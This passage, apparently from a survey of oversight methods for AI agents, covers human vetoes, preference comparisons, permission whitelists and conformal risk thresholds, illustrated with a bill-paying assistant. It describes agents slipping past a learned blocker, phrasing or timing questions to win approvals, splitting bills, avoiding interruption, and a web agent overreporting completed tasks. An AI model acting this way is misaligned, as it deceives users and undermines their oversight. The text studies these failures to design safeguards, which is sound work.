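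The researchers then spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but the correction came after deaths had already occurred and didn't prevent all later ones. An assistant that learns what its user would veto could fail in the same way if some unusual kind of payment scores well on its goal.

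Penalties without blocking worked less well. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them never stopped doing so entirely. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agent kept forgetting what the penalties had taught it. A developer should therefore keep blocking catastrophic actions even after the agent appears to have learned to avoid them.

Vetoes also take a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

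$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time the human needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the human would have needed about 110 days.

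The better the agent behaves, the longer it takes to collect examples of what to block. If an assistant takes 200 actions a month and the user would veto two of them, collecting 120 examples takes five years. A blocker built on a language model should need far fewer examples than one that learns from pixels, but perhaps still more than a user's first few months will provide.

The human could also prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. A user can stop a duplicate payment then, but can't keep a rent payment from failing because of something the assistant bought on Monday.

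Recent work in robotics automates more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, though the human can still take over in an emergency. The human no longer has to watch constantly, but also contributes their judgement less often.

### Choosing between proposals

In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige (2019) have the agent ask for guidance in unfamiliar situations. The agent counts how often it has already asked in similar surroundings, and after $f$ such questions it asks again with probability $p^f$. With $p=0.5$, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With $p=0.99$, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten.

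The agent proposes two actions, and its "parent" picks one or answers "either" or "neither". If the answer is "neither", the agent has to propose two more. When the agent acts without asking, it sometimes records short clips of its behaviour for the parent to compare later. It learns by predicting which action the parent would prefer.

The main test was set on a small island, and the agent died if it fell into the water. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, measured until the agent had learned the best route.

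| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Comparisons afterwards only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Parenting, $p=0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p=0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth agents needed about the same number of answers, but one died 47 times and the other hardly ever. When an action can't be undone, it matters a great deal whether the answer comes before or after it. The parent in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, so real users would get worse results. In another test, agents that had already learned from a parent on 20 or 40 grids needed fewer questions on ten new ones, so the lessons carried over to some extent.

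The option to answer "neither" is important because a choice between two proposals shows which one the user prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. If the assistant asks "Shall I pay the builder from savings or by card?", a user who picks the card may not have realised they could refuse both.

Comparisons can also mislead a system that turns them into scores. Suppose reaching a goal scores 1 and breaking something on the way scores −1. A careless five-step route then scores 0 and a careful seven-step route scores 1. If every step subtracts another point, the totals become −5 and −6, so the careless route scores higher. But if the user only compares clips of equal length, the step penalty lowers both scores equally, so the user's answers fit both ways of scoring. Frye and Feige avoid this by having the agent predict the parent's choices directly, without working out a score.

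Their agent later shows longer clips, because a parent may not see the point of one step until it sees what follows. In a simulated garden, this let the agent water far more plants than the parent's own strategy did. Similarly, a user might object to a transfer between accounts until they saw that it prevented an overdraft fee.

### Pausing at the point of choice

An agent can also ask mid-task, when it reaches a choice that the request didn't settle. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied this with blind and low-vision people, who can't easily see what an agent is choosing between. Four participants first used an ordinary web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but did only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the request was incomplete or several options fitted it. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and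 the agent picked one of several equally cheap flavours without mentioning the rest.

The agent Morae checks for such gaps at every step. It writes itself questions about whether the request is still ambiguous and answers them from what is on the screen. It pauses only when it finds an ambiguity, and first gathers any missing details the user needs to make an informed choice.

On 256 test tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae made about 70% of the necessary pauses. OpenAI's Operator made 59%, and a version of Morae that was only told to pause when unsure made 19%. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it succeeded less often than Operator on the tasks that needed no pause (45% against 56%). Morae ran on GPT-4o, so an agent built on a current model might do better on both measures.

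Ten other blind or low-vision participants then tried Morae, Operator and a fully automatic agent. With Morae, they completed more tasks, chose options that suited them better and felt more in control.

The user's answer is also better evidence of what they would accept if the assistant waits for the details before asking. If it asks "Shall I renew the home insurance?" before looking up the new premium, the user will probably have last year's price in mind, so a yes is poor evidence that they would accept a 200-euro increase.

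### Answers with reasons

A user can give the agent more information by explaining an answer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, collected such explanations for a car-racing game. Users first drove in a learned simulation of the game, deliberately driving unsafely some of the time. They then watched pairs of clips and said whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, they said which they preferred.

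The reason determines how strongly the answer counts. In one suggested setting, preferring a safe clip to an unsafe one gets a label of 1, and preferring the faster of two safe clips gets 0.75. The system then learns a score for each clip so that

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

comes close to the label, where $d$ is the first clip's score minus the second's. A label of 0.75 calls for a difference of about 1.1, while a label of 1 pushes the scores as far apart as training allows.

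Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that, while the system is still uncertain, each safety example has a larger effect on training than an example about speed. This is weaker than the theorem they state, which is that a system trained in this way will put safety before other goals. A thousand comparisons about speed might still outweigh ten about safety. In their experiments with real users, the reasons made the driving safer in the respects that users had named, but sometimes reduced performance or another kind of safety.

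The labels also lose information. If both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5, the same as when both are safe and the user has no preference. The system learns that the two clips are equally good, but not that both are unsafe. A separate "neither" label would fix this.

In ordinary conversation, a user's reason can change the weight of an answer and also show the assistant what to do next, which a bare "no" doesn't. If the user says "No, I'm disputing that bill," the assistant should hold back other payments to the same firm. If the user says "No, the account is low until Friday," it should ask again on Friday.

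### How far a yes reaches

Suppose the user says yes to "Shall I pay this electricity bill for 60 euros?" The user has permitted at least that one payment. The assistant might also take the answer as permission for payments of the same kind, or for anything this user would judge the same way.

The user can settle what counts as "the same kind" if the question spells it out, as in "Shall I also pay future bills from this company, up to 80 euros?" If the question mentions only one bill, the assistant is guessing when it applies the answer to any others.

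To predict which options the user would judge the same way, the assistant has to consider which rules could explain the user's answer. Suppose it starts with three candidate rules.

| The user allows | Starting probability | After a yes to electricity | After a yes to gas as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this electricity company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All household bills | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All payments to known firms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

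The first yes doesn't favor any of the three rules, because it is consistent with all of them. Ten more approvals of electricity bills wouldn't either, though they may matter for deciding when to stop asking about them. To learn whether its permission extends further, the assistant has to ask about a case where the rules give different answers. A single yes about the gas bill is enough to rule out the narrowest rule.

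Zhang and colleagues avoid such inferences in their main method by assuming that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. This is safe, but the robot has to ask more questions. They suggest an exception for features that are guaranteed to have the same answer. If the user is known to feel the same about all boxes, the robot needs to ask about only one.

A household assistant will rarely have such a guarantee, and it can't rely on how similar two cases look instead. The Road Runner Blocker missed a death because it looked different from earlier ones, although the human overseer would have judged it the same way as those. An assistant could make the opposite mistake by treating a forged electricity bill like a real one because the two look identical.

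Answers also depend on circumstances. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors are shut. A user who let the assistant pay a bill when the account held 3,000 euros may not want it to pay the next one when the account holds 80. The assistant should record these circumstances with each approval, even though it can't yet know which ones mattered to the user.

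An assistant can reasonably interpret a yes narrowly and a no broadly, for the same reason that a whitelist is safer than a blacklist. But this only works if the assistant asks again later. If it silently gives up on a whole class of actions after one refusal, the user may never find out what they are missing.

### Silence

Users don't object to most of what an agent does, but the lack of an objection isn't reliable evidence of approval. *Trial without Error* treated every action that the human let through as safe. Some of the labels were wrong, even though the overseers were two of the researchers and watched every frame of a slowed-down game.

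Ordinary users notice much less. Peng and colleagues interviewed their first four participants about cases where the agent had chosen without asking, and in 95% of those cases the participants had never realised there were other options. Sighted users might notice more on a page they are watching, but probably not while the assistant works in the background.

If the user would object to a fraction $a$ of the assistant's actions, notices a fraction $n$ of those and always complains when they notice, then the chance that they would object to an action that drew no complaint is

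$$\frac{a(1-n)}{1-an}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $n=0.95$, silence reduces the chance of an objection from 10% to about 0.6%. With $n=0.05$, it reduces it only to 9.5%. Silence therefore tells the assistant very little unless it has some sign that the user looked, such as opening the list of recent payments. (An explicit yes has a similar weakness if the user approves without reading.)

### Questions phrased to get a yes

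The agent asks questions to find out what the user wants, but it also benefits from getting permission. In the notation used for regret, adding a feature to $F$ never lowers $u(Q,F)$, because it only widens the agent's options. Zhang and colleagues treat $F$ as fixed, so asking reveals what the user allows without changing it. If the wording of a question can affect the answer, the best wording by the same calculation is whichever gets the most permission.

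For the boiler repair, permission to use the savings raises the value of the assistant's best plan from 2 to 9. A wording that raises the chance of a yes from 60% to 80% is therefore worth $0.2\times7=1.4$ by the assistant's criterion, even if the extra approvals come from users who would have refused if they had understood the question. The assistant could ask "The boiler firm needs its money by Friday. Shall I take care of it?" without mentioning the savings. It could also wait until Thursday night, when the user has no time to consider anything else.

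The assistant doesn't need to intend any of this. The Road Runner agent had no concept of a Blocker or of deceiving one. It tried many actions, and those that got past the Blocker and earned points became more frequent. In the same way, an assistant rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to ask misleading questions.

One remedy is to keep the agent from wording its own requests, as Byrnes proposed with his button that sends the supervisor a dump of data. For payments, ordinary code can fill in a form with the payee, the amount, the account and the balance that will remain. This prevents the agent from flattering the user or omitting the amount, but the agent still decides what to propose and when. A fixed form also has no line for facts its designer didn't foresee, such as a dispute over the bill.

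Another approach is to change what the agent gains from an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 version, proving that no permitted plan exists counts as much as finding one, so the part of the agent that asks has no general preference for a yes, though it does have a reason to finish quickly. In the builder example, a no about the new payee ends the questions at once, so an agent that could influence the answer would push for a refusal. This bias is less dangerous because a refusal leaves the builder unpaid but moves no money. The part that carries out the task still benefits from permission, so the developer has to keep it from influencing the questions.

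Frye and Feige's agent has a weaker motive to steer its parent, because in the tasks that the parent supervises it learns only from the parent's choices and gets no reward for reaching the goal. In most of their tests, though, it also kept practising in separate mazes, where reaching the goal earned a reward. In one test, the agent could press a button to remove the risk of being interrupted. After 50 questions to a parent who would never favour this, none of 100 trained agents chose to press it. However, that parent was a program that couldn't be misled. As the clips grow longer, the agent learns to produce whatever sequences the parent prefers, and with a human parent these could include sequences that only look good.

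A developer can also test for steering directly by showing the same proposals to some users in the assistant's words and to others in neutral words. If the assistant's wording gets many more approvals, the extra approvals shouldn't add options to anyone's whitelist. The test works only if the neutral version draws on facts the assistant didn't select, because otherwise both versions will leave out the same things.

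## How much feedback is enough

A usable expansion rule has to specify how many approvals are enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves that number open. It depends mainly on how much a question burdens the user and how much harm an error does.

### A worked expansion rule

Suppose answering a question takes the user half a minute, and suppose for now that the user catches every error. Let $p$ be the probability of an error and $H$ the harm it does, in minutes of the user's time. By the same comparison that decides whether a single question is worth asking, acting unasked is better once

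$$pH < 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{0.5}{H}.$$

If the assistant pays a bill from the wrong account, the user might need 10 minutes to sort it out, so the error rate has to be below 1 in 20. If it pays a fraudster, the user might spend 600 minutes on calls and forms, so the error rate has to be below 1 in 1,200.

The assistant doesn't know its error rate, but it has a record of the user's answers. An option with error rate $p$ gets through $n$ questions without a veto with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.05$ and $n=59$ this is about 0.048. So if the true error rate were 5% or more, a clean run of 59 would happen less than 5% of the time, and in that sense 59 approvals give 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. (The two fives are a coincidence. The limit comes from the harm, and the confidence level is the developer's choice.)

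| Harm of one error | Highest acceptable error rate | Approvals needed, with no veto | Wait at ten uses a week | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 20 | 59 | 6 weeks | Half an hour |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 120 | 358 | 8 months | 3 hours |
| 600 minutes | 1 in 1,200 | 3,594 | About 7 years | 30 hours |

The number of approvals needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, or six for every minute of harm. In the last row, the user would spend 30 hours answering questions to save five minutes a week afterwards, and would probably change banks before finishing. For options like this, one user's record will never justify dropping the question.

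How the assistant treats a veto also matters. A developer who decides in advance to tolerate one veto needs 93 answers instead of 59, and tolerating two vetoes requires 124. Restarting the count after each veto is unreliable, because the assistant can keep asking until it gets 59 approvals in a row by chance. With a true error rate of exactly 5%, that takes about 390 questions on average. If the assistant tests twenty options at once, all of them right at the limit, about one will pass by chance.

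### What shortens the wait

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that neither the agent nor the user changes. Independence is doubtful for bills. If the 59 approvals came from four suppliers, and the assistant's mistakes tend to recur across a supplier's bills, the approvals are closer to four independent observations than to 59. The wait may therefore be longer than the table shows, which makes shortcuts more attractive.

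The most effective way to collect enough feedback is to pool records across users. If 360 users each make ten payments a week, the developer collects about 3,600 answers in a week. But pooled answers only show how the assistant does on average. If 1% of users have unusual finances and all the errors fall on them, an average error rate of 1 in 1,200 means a rate of 1 in 12 for those users.

The developer can also begin with a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible error rates before the user has answered anything. One convenient prior, with density proportional to $(1-p)^{b-1}$, has the same effect as starting with $b$ clean approvals. If testing before release justifies $b=3{,}000$, the user needs to supply only the remaining 594, which takes a little over a year. Justifying the 3,000 is difficult, because tests on invented accounts may not contain the bills that go wrong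 in real ones.

A cap on the amount reduces $H$ instead. If the assistant must ask before paying more than 100 euros, and this cuts the worst error from 600 minutes to 60, the wait falls from seven years to eight months. Unlike a prior, a cap doesn't require anybody to be right about the error rate, but it must be combined with a limit on the monthly total.

### Copying the baseline where the record is thin

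The worked rule applies to one option at a time, but an agent usually has to choose among several, some with long records and some with hardly any. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) addresses this case with SPIBB, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of records and can't experiment.

Its inputs are the records, the baseline policy that produced them and a minimum count $N_\wedge$. For each situation $x$ and action $a$, SPIBB counts how often the records contain that action in that situation. Where the count $N(x,a)$ is too low, the new policy $\pi$ copies the baseline's probability:

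$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_b(a\mid x)\quad\text{if } N(x,a)<N_\wedge.$$

It puts all the remaining probability on whichever well-recorded action looks best.

Suppose a bookkeeper has dealt with 100 bills that arrived early. She paid 70 at once, held 25 until the due date and negotiated a discount on 5. If the minimum count is 10, the assistant has to keep negotiating in 5% of cases, even if all five negotiations went very well. In the other 95%, it can pay at once or hold the bill, depending on which worked out better. An action the bookkeeper never took has a count of zero and a probability of zero, so the assistant won't take it either. Somebody other than the assistant therefore has to supply the first examples of any new option, which is a serious limitation.

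The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than a margin $\zeta$. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the formula for that margin to give the count it requires:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ sets how quickly later rewards lose value, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a world of 25 squares and four moves, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma=0.95$. Under the formula, they would need about 33 million observations of each choice to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the new policy loses no more than 0.1. They mostly used counts between 5 and 20.

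The theorem doesn't justify the small counts, so the evidence for them is experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and when one of these happened to turn out well, the learner adopted it. SPIBB avoided this, with slight exceptions when both the minimum count and the set of records were very small.

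They also tested SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, where no position recurs exactly. A record of the same action at a distance $d$ from the present position added $1-d$ to the count, or nothing if $d$ was more than 1. SPIBB improved the average result with a minimum count of 1, but the worst tenth of runs improved only when the minimum was at least 8. A household assistant could count a gas bill partly towards electricity bills in the same way, if its developer has a sensible measure of how different the two are.

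### Growing outwards from a safe setting

SPIBB needs records of an action before using it more often. SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), can permit an untried option if it is similar to one that has gone well.

SafeOpt starts with a set of possible settings, at least one setting known to be safe, and a safety threshold $h$. It also needs a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. After each trial it receives a noisy score, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives a range for the true score of every setting. The ranges narrow as scores come in. If $\ell(x)$ is the bottom of the range for a setting $x$ already in the safe set, SafeOpt admits a new setting $x'$ when

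$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two.

Suppose the setting is the largest bill the assistant pays without asking. The user rates the assistant's work from 0 to 10, and the rating must not fall below 6. It changes by at most 0.05 for each euro the limit changes. The assistant has used a limit of 60 euros for a while, and the bottom of the estimated range for the rating at that limit is 8. It can then allow limits up to 100 euros, because $8-0.05\times40=6$. If ratings at 100 euros eventually raise the bottom of the range there to 7, it can allow limits up to 120 euros.

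A simpler version admits a setting as soon as the bottom of its own range clears the threshold, without needing $L$. Sui and colleagues mention this as a practical alternative, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to tune a wireless network. In both versions, SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be best or might enlarge the safe set. It therefore uses some of its feedback to lengthen the list, whereas an assistant that asks only when a bill arrives gets feedback only on the bills that happen to arrive.

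The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after enough trials it finds nearly the best setting it can reach. It may be unable to reach some settings the user would accept. If a user is happy for the assistant to pay bills under 100 euros and the 900-euro rent, but nothing in between, SafeOpt will never get to the rent, because every path there passes through settings the user dislikes.

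In a test with film ratings, the threshold was the average rating, and SafeOpt started from one film the user liked. For a user who gave *Return of the Jedi* top marks, it suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth suggestion from an algorithm without the safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. Over many users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe suggestions. The results were similar on data from rats with spinal injuries, where a bad pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful.

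The promise depends on the ranges being wide enough. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that algorithms of this type assume a suitable scaling factor for the ranges is available. If the developer chooses too small a factor, the bottom of the range is too high and SafeOpt admits settings it shouldn't.

For a household assistant, the more basic problem is that widening the list safely requires safety to decline gradually from one option to the next. That is plausible for the size of a bill or how many days early to pay it, but not for payees, because the assistant may get no mildly bad result as a warning before it pays a forged invoice. Scoring safety separately from usefulness, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) does for robots, would also help. Otherwise, a user who loves having the bills paid may give high ratings to an assistant that is taking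 growing risks with them.

### A budget for harmful actions

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no assumption about smoothness. The method takes any system that scores cases and uses a set of past cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the expected loss within a chosen limit.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply this to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model they call the Guardian looks at the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. Past actions with known outcomes then determine the threshold. If $k(\tau)$ of the $n$ past actions were harmful and scored $\tau$ or less, and $\alpha$ is the budget, the threshold is

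$$\hat\tau=\sup\Big\{\tau:\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The agent carries out any action that scores no more than $\hat\tau$. For actions that score higher, a second model, the Diagnostician, requests the user's confirmation, prompts the agent to reconsider, or aborts.

Suppose the assistant has 99 past proposals and the user objected to eight of them. The five lowest scores among those eight are 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80. With a budget of 5%, the threshold can rise to just under 0.80, because four objectionable proposals are allowed below it: $(4+1)/100=0.05$. With a budget of 1%, none are allowed below it, so the threshold can rise only to just under 0.35. With a budget of 0.5%, no threshold works, and the assistant has to ask about everything.

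The formula includes the extra 1 in case the next proposal is harmful too. The guarantee requires the past cases and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order was equally likely. The next case is then like a random draw from the whole collection, and the expected share of proposals that are both harmful and carried out is at most $\alpha$.

With no vetoes, the rule reduces to $1/(n+1)\le\alpha$. That takes 19 cases for a limit of 5% and 1,199 for a limit of 1 in 1,200, about a third of the numbers in the worked example, because the guarantee is weaker. An option with a true error rate of 10% gets through 19 cases without a veto about 14% of the time, so the chance that it passes *and* then fails on the next use is only 1.4%, well within the 5% limit. But if it does pass, it still fails one time in ten. A user who wants to know about the options actually on the list needs the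 larger number of cases.

Feng and colleagues wrapped CORA around an existing agent, AutoGLM, and tested it on 150 harmful phone tasks. The tasks covered harmful requests, malicious text on the screen and mistakes by the agent.

| Agent | Steps carried out | Steps both harmful and carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 0.4% |
| AutoGLM alone | 44.4% | 3.6% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 47.5% | 24.4% |
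| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 46.5% | 4.3% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 79.8% | 4.4% |

The table's first column is labelled "goal achievement", but by the paper's definition it counts only steps that went ahead. In the table, CORA let far more steps through at about the same rate of harm as AutoGLM alone. Across these tasks and 150 harmless ones, the harm rate was 2.2%, and CORA sent 0.4% of the steps in harmless tasks to the Diagnostician. CORA was much less discriminating on another benchmark, MobileRisk, where it recognised 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

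A separate test on 1,075 held-out steps used a budget of 5%. With the calibrated threshold, 90% of steps went ahead, including harmful ones that made up 2.4% of all steps. With the highest threshold that the researchers had set by hand, the figures were 89% and 1.9%, so calibration hardly improved performance. Calibration is useful because it lets the developer choose a threshold without trial and error on real users.

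In another comparison, the same calibrated threshold gave 5.7%, which is over the budget. The guarantee is about averages, so one overshoot doesn't contradict it. But 93% of steps went ahead in that comparison, so the Diagnostician may have let through some steps that the Guardian had stopped, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the gate.

CORA calibrates its threshold on the developer's data, so by itself it does not adapt to a particular user. It becomes a rule for widening the list of permitted options if the developer recalculates the threshold as that user's answers come in.

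### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the user has approved 59 payments and vetoed none, all between 30 and 65 euros. This is decent evidence about the next 50-euro bill but little evidence about a 900-euro one. Large payments differ from small ones in who sends the invoice, how often somebody forges it and what the user wants checked first. They are also rare, so if the assistant counts them separately and the user has one large renewal a year, it will need 59 years to collect as many approvals.

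A low overall error rate can hide this kind of failure. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the parts of a tool call, such as the recipient, the account and the text of a message. If parts of one kind make up a share $s$ of the total, an overall error budget of $\alpha$ allows an error rate as high as $\alpha/s$ for that kind. Parts that specify a destination made up about 12% of the paper's data, so an overall budget of 1% could allow about 8% of them to be wrong. In one test, a system with a 10% budget let through every attacked destination, even though its overall error rate was only 2.9%.

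To address this, Rahman and colleagues give each kind of part its own budget and threshold. This worked for destinations, which had at least 145 past cases for each model. With a 1% budget, errors were between 0% and 0.3%, although the detector in that test had partial access to the attackers' text. The agents also became considerably less useful. The approach couldn't work for passwords and other credentials, which had at most 22 cases, too few to support a budget below about 4%. They therefore pool the rarest kinds into one high-risk group. A developer of payment assistants could similarly pool large payments with payments to new payees, and accept that the threshold for the group will be strict.

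The record can also be misleading because it contains only proposals that the assistant chose to make while the user was checking them. An assistant that gains from a longer list has a reason to propose easy cases first, or to split one bill into ten small ones and collect ten approvals. A fraudster can similarly send small, genuine invoices for a year and then a large false one. In both cases the next payment isn't a random draw from the same collection as the earlier ones, so the user can't rely on the 59 approvals or the conformal guarantee to judge it.

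The 59 approvals were given to a particular model with particular tools, and a developer may replace that model every few months. At ten payments a week, the user gives about 130 answers in three months. That is enough to requalify actions that risk a ten-minute error after each update, but not those that risk a 600-minute one. The easiest check is to run the new model on the old cases and compare its proposals with the user's answers. If it proposes the same action as the old model in all 59, some of the old record carries over, but only for similar cases.

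*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) offers a more formal way to carry trust over from one version of an agent to the next. It uses data from the old, safe policy to decide how far the new one may depart from it within the user's stated tolerance for risk. The new version therefore starts close to its predecessor instead of from nothing.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses models designed to keep learning while in use, which breaks exchangeability. Its guarantee is supposed to hold at every moment, so a developer can check after each answer without being misled by a lucky streak. In a test with a medical language model that was updated during use, the running error rate stayed within limits of 20%, 25% and 30% in all 20 runs at each limit. These limits are all far higher than 1 in 1,200.

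### When the list should shrink

Once an option is on the list, the assistant stops asking about it, so the record won't show whether the assistant later gets worse. The assistant should therefore keep asking about a random sample. Suppose it makes ten payments a week and checks one at random with the user, and its error rate rises to 20%. The user will catch the first error after about five weeks on average, and by then about nine others will have gone through. That is tolerable for errors that take ten minutes to fix, but the assistant needs to check more often when errors are more harmful.

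A single caught error doesn't always justify removing an entry. For a ten-minute error, one mistake in 93 or more checked cases is still compatible with an error rate below 5%. If the user has checked only 60 cases, the entry should come off until they have checked more. For a 600-minute error, keeping the entry after one mistake would require about 5,700 checked cases, so in practice the entry always comes off. The cause also matters. If the assistant went wrong because one supplier had changed its bank account, it makes sense to withdraw permission for that supplier only.

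Some events should suspend an entry before anything has gone wrong:

- The developer replaces the model, or an update lets the tool do something it couldn't do before.
- The user's circumstances change, for example because they move house or the account runs low.
- A bill falls outside the range of the cases the user approved.
- The assistant hasn't used the permission for a long time. One question a year per entry costs half a minute.

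The user should also be able to withdraw any permission immediately and without giving a reason, because if the withdrawal is a mistake, the agent usually only has to ask a few extra questions.

SafeOpt, as Sui and colleagues describe it, can only grow its safe set, because it assumes that the true score of a setting never changes. A developer who wanted to use it for years would have to discard old ratings and let the set shrink to match. A conformal threshold can fall without such changes when the developer recalculates it. In the example with 99 proposals and a 5% budget, one more objection, to a proposal that scored 0.30, lowers the threshold from just under 0.80 to just under 0.71.

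When an entry comes off the list, the assistant should tell the user and go back to asking about it. Otherwise, a user who has stopped watching the due dates would learn of the change from a reminder for an unpaid bill.

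## What can be proved about agents that defer to a mentor

Tolerating one error in 20 makes sense when each error wastes ten minutes of the user's time, but some errors are permanent. If the assistant cancels the subscription that stored ten years of photographs, the photographs are lost even if it learns to leave such subscriptions alone. Several researchers have asked what an agent can guarantee when some errors are irreversible and it can hand a decision to a trusted human.

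### Why learning from mistakes fails

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning concern *regret*, the reward an agent misses compared with the best way of behaving. Typically, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent runs longer. The agent tries everything and keeps what works, so its early mistakes matter less over time.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example in which this fails. In the first state, action $a$ earns one point per step and leaves the agent there. Action $b$ moves the agent to the second state, a *trap* where it earns nothing forever, whatever it does. In a mirror-image world, $a$ leads to the trap and $b$ is safe.

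An agent must make its first move without knowing which of two worlds it is in. If it chooses $a$ with probability $q$, it loses all the possible reward with probability $1-q$ in one world and $q$ in the other. In at least one world, it therefore loses at least half the possible reward on average, however long it runs.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assumption. Some results assume that there are none, and others assume that the agent is reset at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as a success because every action there is equally good. Kosoy notes that algorithms built for this last kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter. The agent can also start with knowledge of what is safe, as SafeOpt does, or get that knowledge from a human while it learns.

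### Delegating until an action is surely safe

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the world works and how an *advisor*, her term for the mentor, behaves in it. At every step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor, which acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action.

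The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and for a while follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it also checks the other hypotheses, and it delegates to the advisor if the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

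The check works because the advisor avoids traps. An action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe under all of them. In the two-state example, for each action there is a world in which the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the mirror-image world, so the agent never needs to ask again.

The agent starts with the advisor's behaviour as its baseline policy and departs from it as it rules out hypotheses. It can surpass the advisor. For example, someone who chooses at random among ten safe actions is a good enough advisor, and the agent can learn which of the ten is best.

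Kosoy's theorem bounds the agent's average regret and its number of delegations in terms of how far ahead it plans. If the planning horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations grows only tenfold. But both bounds contain a factor that grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For a thousand hypotheses, this factor is about 32,000. The theorem also requires that the numbers of states and actions be finite, that one of the hypotheses be true, and that the developer fix the horizon in advance. The method suits a machine with a few possible faults much better than a household's finances.

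### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. The list could include every world that a computer program can simulate, so assuming that it contains the truth is fairly harmless.

Cohen and Hutter's agent judges each plan by its expected reward in the worst plausible world. It is unsure about the world, whereas the pessimistic robot in inverse reward design was unsure about its goal. To decide which worlds are plausible, the agent takes world models in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$. It ignores the rest because planning for every conceivable world would be too pessimistic, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism does more harm than good.

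Suppose the assistant receives an invoice and considers three possible worlds. The table scores two plans from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Genuine invoice, no hurry (60%) | Genuine invoice, due today (30%) | Forged invoice (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait for confirmation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With $\beta=0.85$, the assistant considers only the first two worlds. The worst score is 0.9 for paying and 0.5 for waiting, so it pays. With $\beta=0.95$, it also considers the forgery, so the worst score for paying falls to 0 and the assistant waits.

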